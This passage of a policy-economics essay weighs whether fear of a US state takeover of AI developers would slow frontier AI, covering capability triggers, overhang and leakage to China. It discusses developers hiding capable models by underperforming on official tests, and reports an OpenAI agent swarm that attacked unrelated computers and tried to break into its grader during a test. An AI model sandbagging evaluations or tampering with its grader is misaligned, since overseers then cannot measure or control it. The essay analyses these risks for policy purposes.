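Now let AI do all the labour. Suppose the number of AI researchers grows in line with both compute and algorithmic efficiency, since better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. If algorithms improve at a rate a and compute grows at a rate g, labour grows at g + a, and the long-run formula becomes

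a = 0.95 × (0.33g + 0.67(g + a)) = 0.95g + 0.64a

which gives a = 2.6g. Without this feedback, algorithms improve at only 0.95g. Full automation would therefore make the time horizon grow nearly twice as fast, but its growth would still be proportional to that of compute. Halving compute growth would roughly cancel the speed-up from automation.

This depends on the 0.64 being less than 1. If it were more than 1, algorithms would improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, and a shortage of investment would not stop them. The 0.64 comes from rough estimates for one company, and it would be higher if better algorithms made AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous. So lower investment probably still slows AI when AI does much of the research, but we can't be confident that it always will.

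### Is AI more like oil or forests?

Fear of takeover may leave developers with less compute, and it may also change how owners use the assets they already have. *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (Bohn and Deacon, 1997) studies this second effect in oil and forests.

In theory, an owner who may lose an asset cares less about its future income. If interest rates are 5% and the owner sees a 10% chance each year of losing everything, they will value future income as if the interest rate were about 17%. A forest owner then has a reason to cut the trees down now, which takes little equipment. But oil producers must pay for exploration, wells and pipelines before they can sell any oil, and investors who expect to lose their wells will not drill them.

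Bohn and Deacon used political records from 1950 to 1988 to build an index of how secure ownership was in different countries. They weighted the type of government and events such as revolutions, purges and constitutional changes by each one's relationship with investment in 3,225 observations, each covering one country in one year. They then compared the index with what happened to oil and forests.

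| Outcome | Difference associated with a one-standard-deviation change in ownership security |
|---|---|
| Wells drilled per year | 46% more where ownership is more secure |
| Oil extracted relative to known reserves | 25% more where ownership is more secure |
| Change in forest area, 1980–1985 | 2.32 percentage points worse where ownership is less secure |

The forest figure comes from 71 countries and is about half the average change in their forests over those five years. Insecure ownership was associated with slower oil extraction and faster forest loss. The version published in the *American Economic Review*, Deacon and Bohn (2000), also concludes that ownership risk slows resource use in some circumstances.

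Fear of takeover should slow the training of new frontier models, because a developer has to pay for chips, power and staff long before it has anything to sell, much as an oil company has to pay for drilling before it can sell any oil. But it could speed up the release of a finished model, which, like a standing forest, can make money quickly without another large investment. An owner who expected the state to take the company next year would want to release the model soon and sign up as many customers as possible.

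The prospect of a takeover may not hurry developers much. Unlike an uncut tree, which keeps growing, an unreleased AI model soon loses its value as rivals overtake it. Developers therefore already have good reason to release models quickly, and a takeover that might happen in five years would hardly add to it.

The oil results are also hard to apply to a sudden scare, because Bohn and Deacon mostly compared secure countries with insecure ones, and ownership security changed little over time within most countries. When they allowed for permanent differences between countries, ownership security no longer had a significant relationship with drilling and extraction. They also looked at changes within 25 countries separately. In Iran, Iraq and Oman, where ownership was unusually insecure and changeable, companies extracted oil faster when ownership became less secure, presumably to sell the oil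 before they lost it. In four other countries, they extracted it more slowly.

If investors came to fear that the US government would take over AI developers, perceived risk would rise within a single country that they have long considered safe. The early response might therefore look like Iran's, with developers getting as much use as they can from the data centres they have already built. The slowdown would come later, when they needed money for new ones.

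### Stopping short of a capability trigger

A capability trigger could slow the frontier much more sharply than a general fall in investment, because it gives developers a reason to stop at a particular point. Suppose a company's business is worth 100 if it stays just below the trigger. Building a more capable model costs 20 and raises the value to 150, but the company then faces a 50% chance of takeover, with a compensation share of 40%. Crossing the trigger is worth

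150 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) − 20 = 85

so the company stops. Without the threat of takeover, crossing would be worth 130 and the company would go ahead.

Here too, the deterrent depends on poor compensation. If compensation were more than 60%, crossing would be worth more than 100 and the company would no longer stop. It would also cross with 40% compensation if it thought the chance of takeover was below a third.

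A rival can also remove the deterrent. If the rival crosses the trigger and takes customers with its better model, staying below the trigger may be worth only 60. Crossing is then the better choice, even with the same risk of takeover.

| | Rival stops | Rival crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | 100 | 60 |
| Company crosses | 85 | 85 |

For simplicity, the table assumes that crossing is worth 85 whatever the rival does. Two such companies would prefer to stop if each could rely on the other to stop. But a company that thinks its rival is more than 37.5% likely to cross does better to cross first. The trigger could deter companies for years and then stop working within weeks because of a rumour about someone else's training run.

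### Hiding a capable model

A company could also build the more capable model and hide it, for example by using it only internally or by making it do badly on official tests. If hiding the model costs 5 and lowers the chance of takeover from 50% to 20%, crossing is worth 150 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) − 25 = 107, which is more than the 100 from stopping. The frontier would then appear to have stopped at the trigger while the most capable models kept improving in secret.

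Anthropic observes that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, so companies could feasibly hide AI development. *When AI Builds AI*, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on companies' "patchy, voluntary releases of information". Companies would be less willing to publish figures on automated research if a high figure could lead to a state takeover.

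The company might be able to delay the trigger without lying. METR had trouble measuring horizons much above 16 hours with its existing tasks, so a trigger set at a one-month horizon would be hard to enforce without new tests. Kwa and colleagues also found that models' horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If the gap were fivefold and horizons doubled every four months, persuading officials to use the 80% figure would delay the trigger by about nine months.

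The state could discourage hiding by refusing to compensate owners who were caught. In the example, hiding would then be worth 150 × 0.8 − 25 = 95, so the company would go back to stopping, which is worth 100. But this works only while its rival also stops. Once the rival crosses, stopping is worth 60, crossing openly 85 and hiding still 95. The company would then do better to cross openly only if inspectors were good enough to keep a hidden model's chance of takeover above about 27%.

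## Would slower scaling make AI safer?

If fear of a takeover halved the growth of compute, AI might reach a one-month time horizon about a year later than it otherwise would. The delay would make AI safer only if people used the extra time well and AI did not quickly catch up afterwards.

### What people could do with more time

Some safety research has to happen in sequence. A researcher who wants a training method that stops models from deceiving people might train a model, test it, work out why the method failed and design the next method around that failure. Six rounds of four months each would take two years. Doubling her staff would let her try more ideas in each round, but the sixth round still could not start before the fifth ended. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone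 Dies*, applies this reasoning to *alignment*, the problem of building AI systems that want what their designers intend. On this view, nobody is close to a solution, and building more powerful systems sooner does not bring one closer.

More time would also let people study accidents before stronger models arrive. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The agents targeted computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that METR published its investigation on 26 August, which was more than a month after the attack. Micah Carroll, a researcher at OpenAI, expects models that significantly raise the damage from misuse or misalignment to arrive every couple of weeks. At that rate, two or three of them could appear during a single investigation.

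Institutions are even slower. The courts took about six months to rule on one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic, long enough for time horizons to more than double at the recent pace. Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI so that society and alignment research could keep up, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

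### Two appeals for a slower pace

In late July, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reproduces it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatories. The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They add that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

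The letter's signatories do not ask anyone to slow down now. Fortune (2026) describes the wording as careful and slightly vague, and thezvi thinks this is why so many people could sign. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. About 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a rough count using LinkedIn for staff numbers. Dean Ball, who had by then joined OpenAI, said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter was too soft. In particular, he doubted that better security or oversight would help once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

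Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter and went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, because competition law may forbid such agreements.
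3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. For China, Amodei sets out four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Developers would keep training models during the slowdown. They would use the extra time to run their operations more carefully, test models for longer, and work on alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

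In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. For example, a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before it could help build its successors. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wishes Amodei would say whether he would want a pause that included everyone.

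People who want a slower pace disagree about how much time safety researchers need. Amodei thinks an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland (2026), replying for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The delay from a serious fall in investment could give researchers about as much time as they need if Amodei is right, but would give them only a small part of it if Lifland is right.

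The signatories and Amodei want people to decide when a slowdown starts, whom it covers and what developers do in the meantime. Investors who held back money because they expected to lose it in a state takeover would decide none of this, and developers could spend whatever they still had as they liked. The appeals therefore support the premise that slower frontier development is safer, but they don't endorse this way of slowing it.

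### Could a slowdown lead to a dangerous catch-up?

A slowdown might only postpone progress, which would then come all at once. *Overhang* is unused potential, such as cheaper chips, that builds up during a slowdown and allows a fast catch-up afterwards.

Suppose a developer stops training larger models for three years, while chips improve so that each year the same money buys 1.5 times as much compute as the year before. When the pause ends, its old budget buys 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 times as much compute. The developer can jump straight to a model that it would otherwise have reached in smaller steps, and nobody will have studied the models in between.

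Other things may also improve during the pause. Suppose researchers triple the efficiency of training algorithms each year, and the amount investors are willing to spend grows 2.2-fold a year, roughly as OpenAI's compute spending did in the year to mid-2025. The size of the jump then follows from Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, given in the last section, that a 1% rise in training compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.45%. "Effective compute" in the table means compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

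| What keeps growing during a three-year pause | Jump in effective compute afterwards | Jump in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 3.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Compute per dollar and algorithms | 91-fold | 7.6-fold |
| Compute per dollar, algorithms and available money | 970-fold | 22-fold |

Without a pause, growth in all three would have lengthened the horizon by the same factor of 22, but gradually. In the bottom row, the developer therefore catches up completely, making three years of progress at once. In the top row, its horizon ends up about a thirteenth as long as it would have been without the pause.

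A slowdown caused by fear of takeover should look more like the top row, because fear limits the available money, and a developer with less compute for experiments finds better algorithms more slowly. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (AI Impacts) draws a similar distinction between a legal cap on the size of training runs, which is the kind of policy most likely to create overhang, and a policy that makes compute more expensive, to which overhang clearly does not apply. Scarce capital affects a developer in much the same way as expensive compute.

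Stein-Perlman adds that rapid catch-up happens only if the restriction ends suddenly and developers can use the extra compute well. They may not be able to, since a very large training run goes better if the company did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. Fear of takeover could end suddenly, for example after an election or a law that guaranteed full compensation. But data centres are slow to build, so even a large increase in investment would take time to turn into compute.

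### Has overhang happened before?

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs for historical cases of overhang. The graphs came from 21 case studies of technological progress and a database with 135 entries, mostly on the costs and production of different technologies. He looked for a clear trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found that pattern, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also looked for technologies that a government had banned and later fully legalized.

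Heninger found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once someone put one in a car, record speeds rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend, and then stalled again. But hardly anyone was spending money on land speed records. Heninger suspects that in a more important field someone would have tried a jet engine earlier, and growth would have been smoother.

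Optical cables fit the pattern better on a graph, but their pause came from a technical obstacle, because engineers needed three changes to work at the same time before they could move to the next generation. Prohibition is the obvious case of a ban that a government later reversed, but Heninger could not find alcohol production costs from before and after it. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

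He offers some tentative reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a restriction completely. Biologists paused experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for instance, and strict guidelines replaced the pause a year later. Investors and talented people also leave a field that looks blocked, and they may not come back. And if the blocked industry was a major buyer of a key input, that input will improve more slowly.

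If frontier developers cut their orders, chips would probably still get cheaper, but more slowly. The usual argument that AI is different is that compute will get cheaper whatever happens to frontier training, because people who buy chips for video games and for running existing models would keep chipmakers investing. This is partly right, since companies could keep selling today's models for years without training better ones, and they would need a lot of chips to do it. But AI developers now matter far more to chipmakers than record-breaking cars ever did to the makers of jet engines.

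Heninger's search is evidence that overhang is not the normal result of a pause. It is weaker evidence on whether AI would be an exception, because few technologies in his data depended on an input that was improving as fast as chips are. He still considers overhang plausible enough to worry about.

Those who favour slowing down argue more generally that a slowdown's direct effect is to delay dangerous systems, and that a side effect such as overhang is usually smaller than the effect that causes it. Overhang makes matters worse only if developers catch up so fast that safety researchers lose more than they gained. Suppose that without a slowdown researchers would have 24 months with models just short of dangerous. A slowdown adds 36 months before that period, but the overhang shortens the period to 6 months. Researchers gain 36 early months and lose 18 late ones. Dangerous systems still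 arrive 18 months later, but anyone who thinks a late month is worth more than two early ones should prefer no slowdown.

Rushing ahead is not a reliable way to avoid overhang either. Sam Altman argued in 2023 that OpenAI should move fast so that unused chips would not pile up, but he then hurried to build far more computing hardware, as *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* points out. Some overhang would also exist at any pace, because the chips used to train a model can run a large number of copies of it once training ends.

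### Slowing down early or late

A month of extra time is probably worth more shortly before AI becomes dangerous than several years earlier. Stein-Perlman's reasons are that researchers will by then have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what dangerous models will look like, and that governments may be more willing to act. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could not deceive anyone or attack computers in any significant way. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria", but he considers today's models extremely valuable for safety research.

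Fear of takeover is badly timed to make AI safer. Data centres take one to two years to build, so a scare in early 2027 would mostly affect the models of 2028 and later. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. A fall in investment now could not delay that. If the most dangerous systems are instead ten years away, the scare would slow AI when each extra month is worth less. It would help most if those systems were due in perhaps two to five years, though that timing would be a coincidence.

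The effect also depends on which work slows down. In Lifland's model, delaying one pretraining run (the first and usually largest stage of training) by six weeks, while other research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. If developers instead waited 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research, starting in January 2027, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. These are medians from a very uncertain model, but they suggest that a capital shortage would achieve little if developers responded by postponing their largest training runs and protecting their experiments from cuts.

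A capability trigger would come closer to slowing AI at the right time. If officials chose the capability level well, researchers could spend the extra time studying models that were nearly dangerous. But developers might hide their most capable models, which would prevent safety researchers outside those companies from studying them.

### Do more capable models speed up safety research?

Slowing down could also delay the tools that safety researchers need. If better models speed up safety research, a company that holds back its models also slows that research.

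The clearest evidence for this is the Anthropic experiment in which AI agents far outperformed two human researchers at using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. This task is a small version of the alignment problem of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. But it had a numerical score, so the agents could try an idea, see whether the score rose, and try again.

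Many alignment problems have no such score. "We can test whether an AI behaves well," said a Google DeepMind employee who signed the July letter as Xerxes, but he added that nobody can yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. An agent that tries thousands of ideas against a flawed test may just find the ones that exploit the flaw, much as OpenAI's swarm targeted its grader. Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous", and even allowing for those plans, he does not expect a solution within a year or two.

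Even when agents help, they cannot speed up everything. Suppose half of a safety project's time is spent waiting for models to train, and agents make the other half three times as fast. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/3, or about two-thirds, of its original time, so a year of slowdown would produce as much research as 18 months did without agents. Infinitely fast agents would at most double the year's output, because the waiting would remain.

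A year's delay is more useful when researchers have good agents to help them, provided the agents are not themselves the danger, so better models are a reason to slow down late rather than not at all. Stein-Perlman notes that a developer could also keep most of the benefit to safety research by sharing a model with safety researchers without releasing it to the public.

A developer that invests less in compute because it fears a state takeover has fewer AI agents for safety research as well as for making models more capable, and it has to decide which work to cut.

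### What happens to the pace after a takeover?

After a takeover, the state would be the investor and would face no risk of expropriation, so the shortage of capital would end. The government would also own any overhang that had built up.

Some people, including Barnett and Scher, expect the state to speed up AI development. Politicians' statements support this view. The New Indian Express reports that President Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins" on a visit to Ireland, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. A government that believes this has little reason to wait for safety research.

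A government programme on the scale of Apollo would cost about $150 billion a year, only about twice what Anthropic alone has committed to spend within a year. The government might speed up AI more by merging companies. Merging three developers of equal size would create a project with three times the compute of each. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimates, this would lengthen the time horizon about 1.6-fold at first and about 2.6-fold once the extra experiments had produced better algorithms. With horizons doubling every four months, that amounts to between three and six months of progress. If fear of takeover had earlier delayed AI by a year, the merger alone would undo a quarter to a half of that delay. If the state had waited for a capability trigger before taking over, those months would be lost when they were most valuable.

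Public ownership would also end the race between the merged companies. Officials who wanted to go slowly could then do so without losing customers to a domestic rival. They probably wouldn't want to while they see AI mainly as a contest with China, but a serious accident could change their minds.

The opposite view is that a takeover would slow the company down whatever officials wanted. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier developer to imagine how the government might gradually force Anthropic under its control. Employees stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, so a government order takes twice as long as normal to carry out. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, and the company has to reorganize to cover their work. Investors get scared, and the government guarantees the company's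 debts in return for board seats. Classified work then requires security clearances, which split the staff into groups that cannot talk freely to each other. Eventually the state controls a company that is no longer at the frontier.

This is a thought experiment, and jhallard says the specifics are invented. The claim behind it, that money cannot easily replace a good team, has some support. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and in early 2026 it still had not rejoined the leading American developers. Money and chips might not be enough for a government either, especially if it paid civil service salaries.

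But a slower company is not necessarily a safer one. In jhallard's story, the first people to leave are probably senior alignment researchers, because they have strong convictions and can afford to give up their shares. The company would lose safety expertise as well as speed, while competitors the state had not taken over carried on as before.

The slowdown may also shrink as AI takes over more of the research. jhallard admits that a laboratory run by 15 executives and a largely automated research operation would be much easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable people. The government could then replace the executives without losing the researchers. An early takeover is therefore more likely than a late one to slow development by accident. After a late takeover, officials could probably choose the pace, at a time when AI was closest to being dangerous.

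## Would the work move to other countries?

Slower AI development in one country does less for safety if the work continues in another. *Leakage* is the share of capability work lost at home that reappears with other developers or in other countries. If fear of a takeover prevents 100 units of work in the United States but causes 30 extra units abroad, leakage is 30% and the world loses 70 units. If leakage were above 100%, the fear would speed up AI development worldwide.

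### Money and capability

Investors can send money abroad in a day, but AI capability may not move with it. A foreign developer that can't buy the best chips may make much less progress per dollar. Its progress also depends on whether it makes its own discoveries or copies the leader's.

A developer can copy by reading the leader's published methods or by building on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. It can also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. A developer that depends on copying slows down when the leader does, because there is less to copy.

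Suppose the leading AI developer improves by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, roughly the recent trend, and a foreign rival is seven months, or about 8 points, behind. Suppose fear of a state takeover then halves the leader's rate of improvement. The table shows where each developer is two years later, in points above the leader's starting level.

| | Leader | Rival that copies | Independent rival |
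|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 28 | 20 | 20 |
| Leader's growth halves | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| Leader's growth halves and the rival gets more money | 14 | 12 | 24 |

In the bottom row, the extra money lets the copying rival cut its delay from seven months to four and the independent rival improve by 16 points a year instead of 14. The copying rival has more money but worse models than it would have had without the slowdown. The independent rival overtakes the leader within about a year, and the best model in the world is then only 4 points worse than it would have been.

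The independent rival would have reached 20 points without leakage, so leakage accounts for only 4 of its 24. But the progress it makes on its own still limits how far a slowdown in one country can delay dangerous AI. A copying rival could also become more independent as it caught up, because it would have less left to copy and more reason to fund its own research.

### How far behind is China?

The United States attracts far more private AI investment than China, its nearest rival. According to the *2026 AI Index Report*, an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI), US private AI investment in 2025 was more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion. These figures leave out a lot of Chinese state money. Stanford HAI estimates that state investment funds, known as government guidance funds, put $184 billion into Chinese AI firms between 2000 and 2023. But even if the funds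 had spent all of it in 2025, US private investment would still have been nearly one and a half times the combined Chinese total.

The gap in capability is much smaller. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading US models, based on nine tests of hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Two of the tests used questions that developers had not seen, so a model could not do well on them by memorizing the answers.

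The best open-weight models now mostly come from Chinese companies. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed models sold by leading US developers by four months, or 8 points, on average. At 14 points a year, 8 points of progress would take seven months, not four. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that estimates in months depend on the method. Developers release models weeks or months apart, so a new Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as a past US model, and the gap depends on whether it is measured from the next US model above it or the next one below.

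Other measures differ much more. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) puts the best US model's lead at just 2.7% in March 2026 and reports that US and Chinese models have traded places at the top since early 2025. That figure comes from the Arena leaderboard, according to China Innovation Watch's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. Arena asks people which of two answers they prefer and turns their votes into ratings like those used in chess. If the leader's rating were 1,500, a 2.7% lead would be about 40 points, and people would prefer the leader's answers about 56% of the time.

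The gap in hacking ability looks large. *Sovereign by necessity* reports a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The assessors tested whether it could use 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software to run its own code. It succeeded with none, while the most capable closed models succeeded with 20 on average. Kimi K3 did break all the way through a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. The assessors had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not see the whole difference. Still, a Chinese model can be almost as pleasant to use as a US one while being well behind at tasks that matter for safety.

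Copying would help explain how China stays within about seven months of the frontier with so much less private money. It would also help explain why Chinese developers don't seem to have fallen further behind as US progress sped up, with time horizons now doubling about every four months instead of every seven. Without copying, Chinese developers would have had to speed up by about the same amount on their own.

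This isn't proof, because state money may have made up part of the difference and Chinese developers may be more economical. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable US model on five of seven tests. China is probably somewhere between the two rivals in the table, in which case a US slowdown would slow Chinese AI too, but by less.

### What can move and what can't

Uncommitted investment is the easiest thing to move. Researchers can move too, and the United States is already attracting fewer of them. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and *Sovereign by necessity* puts the fall in 2025 alone at 80%. These figures count only arrivals, and the country still has by far the most AI researchers.

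A company can also choose a foreign site for its next office or data centre. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reports that British officials worked on proposals to attract Anthropic after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. The proposals included a bigger London office and a second stock market listing there. Neither would have put much of Anthropic out of the US government's reach. A London listing would let investors sell their shares there, but the models and most of the staff could stay in the United States.

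Training frontier models elsewhere would be much harder. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity*. A developer avoiding both countries would have to compete for the remaining 10% or take the time to build new data centres. Meanwhile, the cost of staying at the frontier would grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year.

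The US government could also stop a developer from taking its chips and models abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close allies easy access to advanced chips, capped imports for most other countries and put the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, but kept the legal powers behind it. The Commerce Department used those powers in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's models. Redwood Research argues that frontier companies probably can't leave the United States, partly because of powers like these.

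Electricity is one reason a developer might want to leave the US. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford's survey, describes decades of underinvestment in the US power grid, while China's reserve margin, a measure of spare generating capacity, has never dropped below 80%. But China is also the main target of US chip controls, so a developer that moved there could have trouble getting chips.

Existing commitments, such as Anthropic's long computing contracts, are harder to move abroad than planned investments. Investors who lose confidence can sell their shares, but this doesn't move the data centres. Leakage to other countries is therefore likely to be low at first and to rise over several years, as investors choose where to build the next generation of data centres.

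Foreign governments may start rival projects even if no US investor moves any money. *Sovereign by necessity* argues that coercion encourages countries to find alternatives, and gives satellite navigation as an example. The United States could deny other countries GPS in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems, for tens of billions of dollars in total. After Anthropic switched off its two newest models in June, the French president similarly warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

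But frontier AI costs much more than satellites. Anthropic's $70 billion of commitments for a single year is probably as much as some of those navigation systems cost over decades. *Sovereign by necessity* concludes that most countries could control how they run AI models but could not train them at the leaders' pace.

Customers can switch to foreign models more easily than developers can move abroad. The Cairo Review argues that US intervention makes Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad because Washington can't turn them off. But customers who run an open-weight model on their own computers may pay its developer nothing, so Chinese developers could gain many users without gaining much money for research.

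### Would Chinese AI start to look less risky?

Quartz's *Can the U.S. win an AI arms race against China*, written soon after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk, argues that the US lead in AI is largely financial. Sovereign wealth funds from the Middle East, Norway and Japan invest in the United States because they expect clear rules and a legally protected way to get their money out. Investors in Chinese AI demand a higher return because they remember government crackdowns. If Washington also punishes companies for political reasons, the difference in risk between investing in the two countries shrinks.

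This is plausible, but a smaller difference in political risk may not move much money. Suppose a project would be worth 130 to its owners in either country without political interference, and investors expect interference to take 2% of that value in the United States and 20% in China. The project is then worth about 127 in the United States and 104 in China. If the expected US loss rises to 10%, the US project is worth 117. Its advantage has fallen from 23 to 13, but it is still worth more than the Chinese project. Only investors who favoured the Chinese project for other reasons, by an amount between 13 and 23, would switch.

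Investors who give up on US AI companies could also buy bonds or property instead of Chinese AI. Some try to persuade officials to change course before they consider leaving. Quartz, citing Reuters, reported that venture firms with stakes in Anthropic were lobbying their contacts in the Trump administration within days of the threat.

### What happened when China frightened its investors

China's crackdown on technology companies is the nearest thing to a test of where investors move their money when they fear the state. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly criticized China's regulators. A month later they cancelled the $37 billion share sale of Alibaba's finance arm, Ant Group, which would have been the largest ever (Mulrenan, 2021, *Tech companies and investors respond to China’s regulatory crackdown*). Regulators fined Alibaba $2.75 billion in April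 2021. By January 2022 Tencent had cut its stake in the retailer JD.com from 17% to 2.3%, and ByteDance had closed its strategic investment department. The state did not take over these companies, but it showed investors how quickly it could reduce the companies' value.

*When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, by Rong, Sokol and colleagues, is the most careful study of the effect on start-ups. It compares 41 industries in which the big internet platforms had been active with 127 others, before and after new antitrust guidelines came into force in February 2021. If both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, any gap that opened between them should be the effect of the guidelines. Relative to the second group, monthly investments in the first fell by 22.66% and the number of new firms fell by 17.37%. Most of the decline in investment was in early-stage funding.

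Rong and colleagues conclude that investors became more cautious and did not simply move their money abroad. That suggests little investment shifted to other countries. However, an earlier version of the study, *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (2023), counted only investments in mainland China, so it can't directly show what investors did elsewhere.

We also can't tell from the study how much total investment fell, because it compares industries with each other. If investment in exposed industries fell by 10% and investment in the others rose by 16%, the relative decline would be about 22%, even though total investment might have grown. The 2023 version reduced this problem by leaving out industries that the government had long supported, where frightened investors were most likely to go.

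Many investors seem to have moved to industries that the crackdown left mostly alone. Venture investment in China reached a record $130.6 billion in 2021, the year of the crackdown, as money moved from internet companies to "hard tech", according to the South China Morning Post's *China venture funding hits record US$131 billion despite crackdown*. A Leiden University lecturer writing for DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, objects to the phrase "tech crackdown" because the campaign hardly touched robotics, semiconductors, business software or biotech. Investors could see which industries the state was targeting and choose others.

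Venture investment in China collapsed later, falling to $33 billion in 2024, according to *DeepSeek’s success masks China’s weakening innovation model* by Groenewegen-Lau. Foreign money fell even faster, to $3.7 billion in 2023, a tenth of its 2021 peak, the South China Morning Post reports.

It's hard to tell how much of this the crackdown caused, because China's economy was also weak and the US government was scrutinizing American investment in Chinese technology. Chinese data rules also made it harder for start-ups to list in New York, which is how many foreign investors had expected to get their money back. KrASIA's *China’s entrepreneurship for everyone era ends as state sets agenda* cites observers who consider the separation of the US and Chinese economies the biggest cause. Fortune (2024) reports that some deals made founders personally liable for loans, and that state-run funds were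 trying to recover money from failed start-ups.

Some of the foreign money probably went to China's neighbours. An investor quoted by Fortune recalled that American backers interested in Asia used to want to meet only China funds, while India struggled for attention. "Today, we are like lepers", the investor said. S&P Global (2025) also cites better prospects in neighbouring markets as a reason China-focused funds were raising so little. But India did not become a frontier AI power as a result, so frontier capability did not move with the money.

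### What became of Chinese AI

Investment in Chinese AI companies fell along with the rest, according to *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026), an analysis for the data company PitchBook.

| Year | Venture investment in Chinese AI (billions of dollars) | Number of deals |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 16.5 | 958 |
| 2021 | 23.3 | 1,408 |
| 2022 | 12.1 | 1,170 |
| 2023 | 7.8 | 1,019 |
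| 2024 | 11.0 | 917 |
| 2025 | 10.5 | 1,013 |

Funding in China fell by two-thirds in two years and had recovered only slightly by 2025. Yet Chinese models have stayed within 14 months of the US frontier since 2023, and DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top US model on the Arena leaderboard in February 2025. Funding then started to return, with Chinese AI companies raising $9.1 billion in roughly the first 100 days of 2026. Four AI and chip companies raised another $2.4 billion by listing in Hong Kong within eight days in January.

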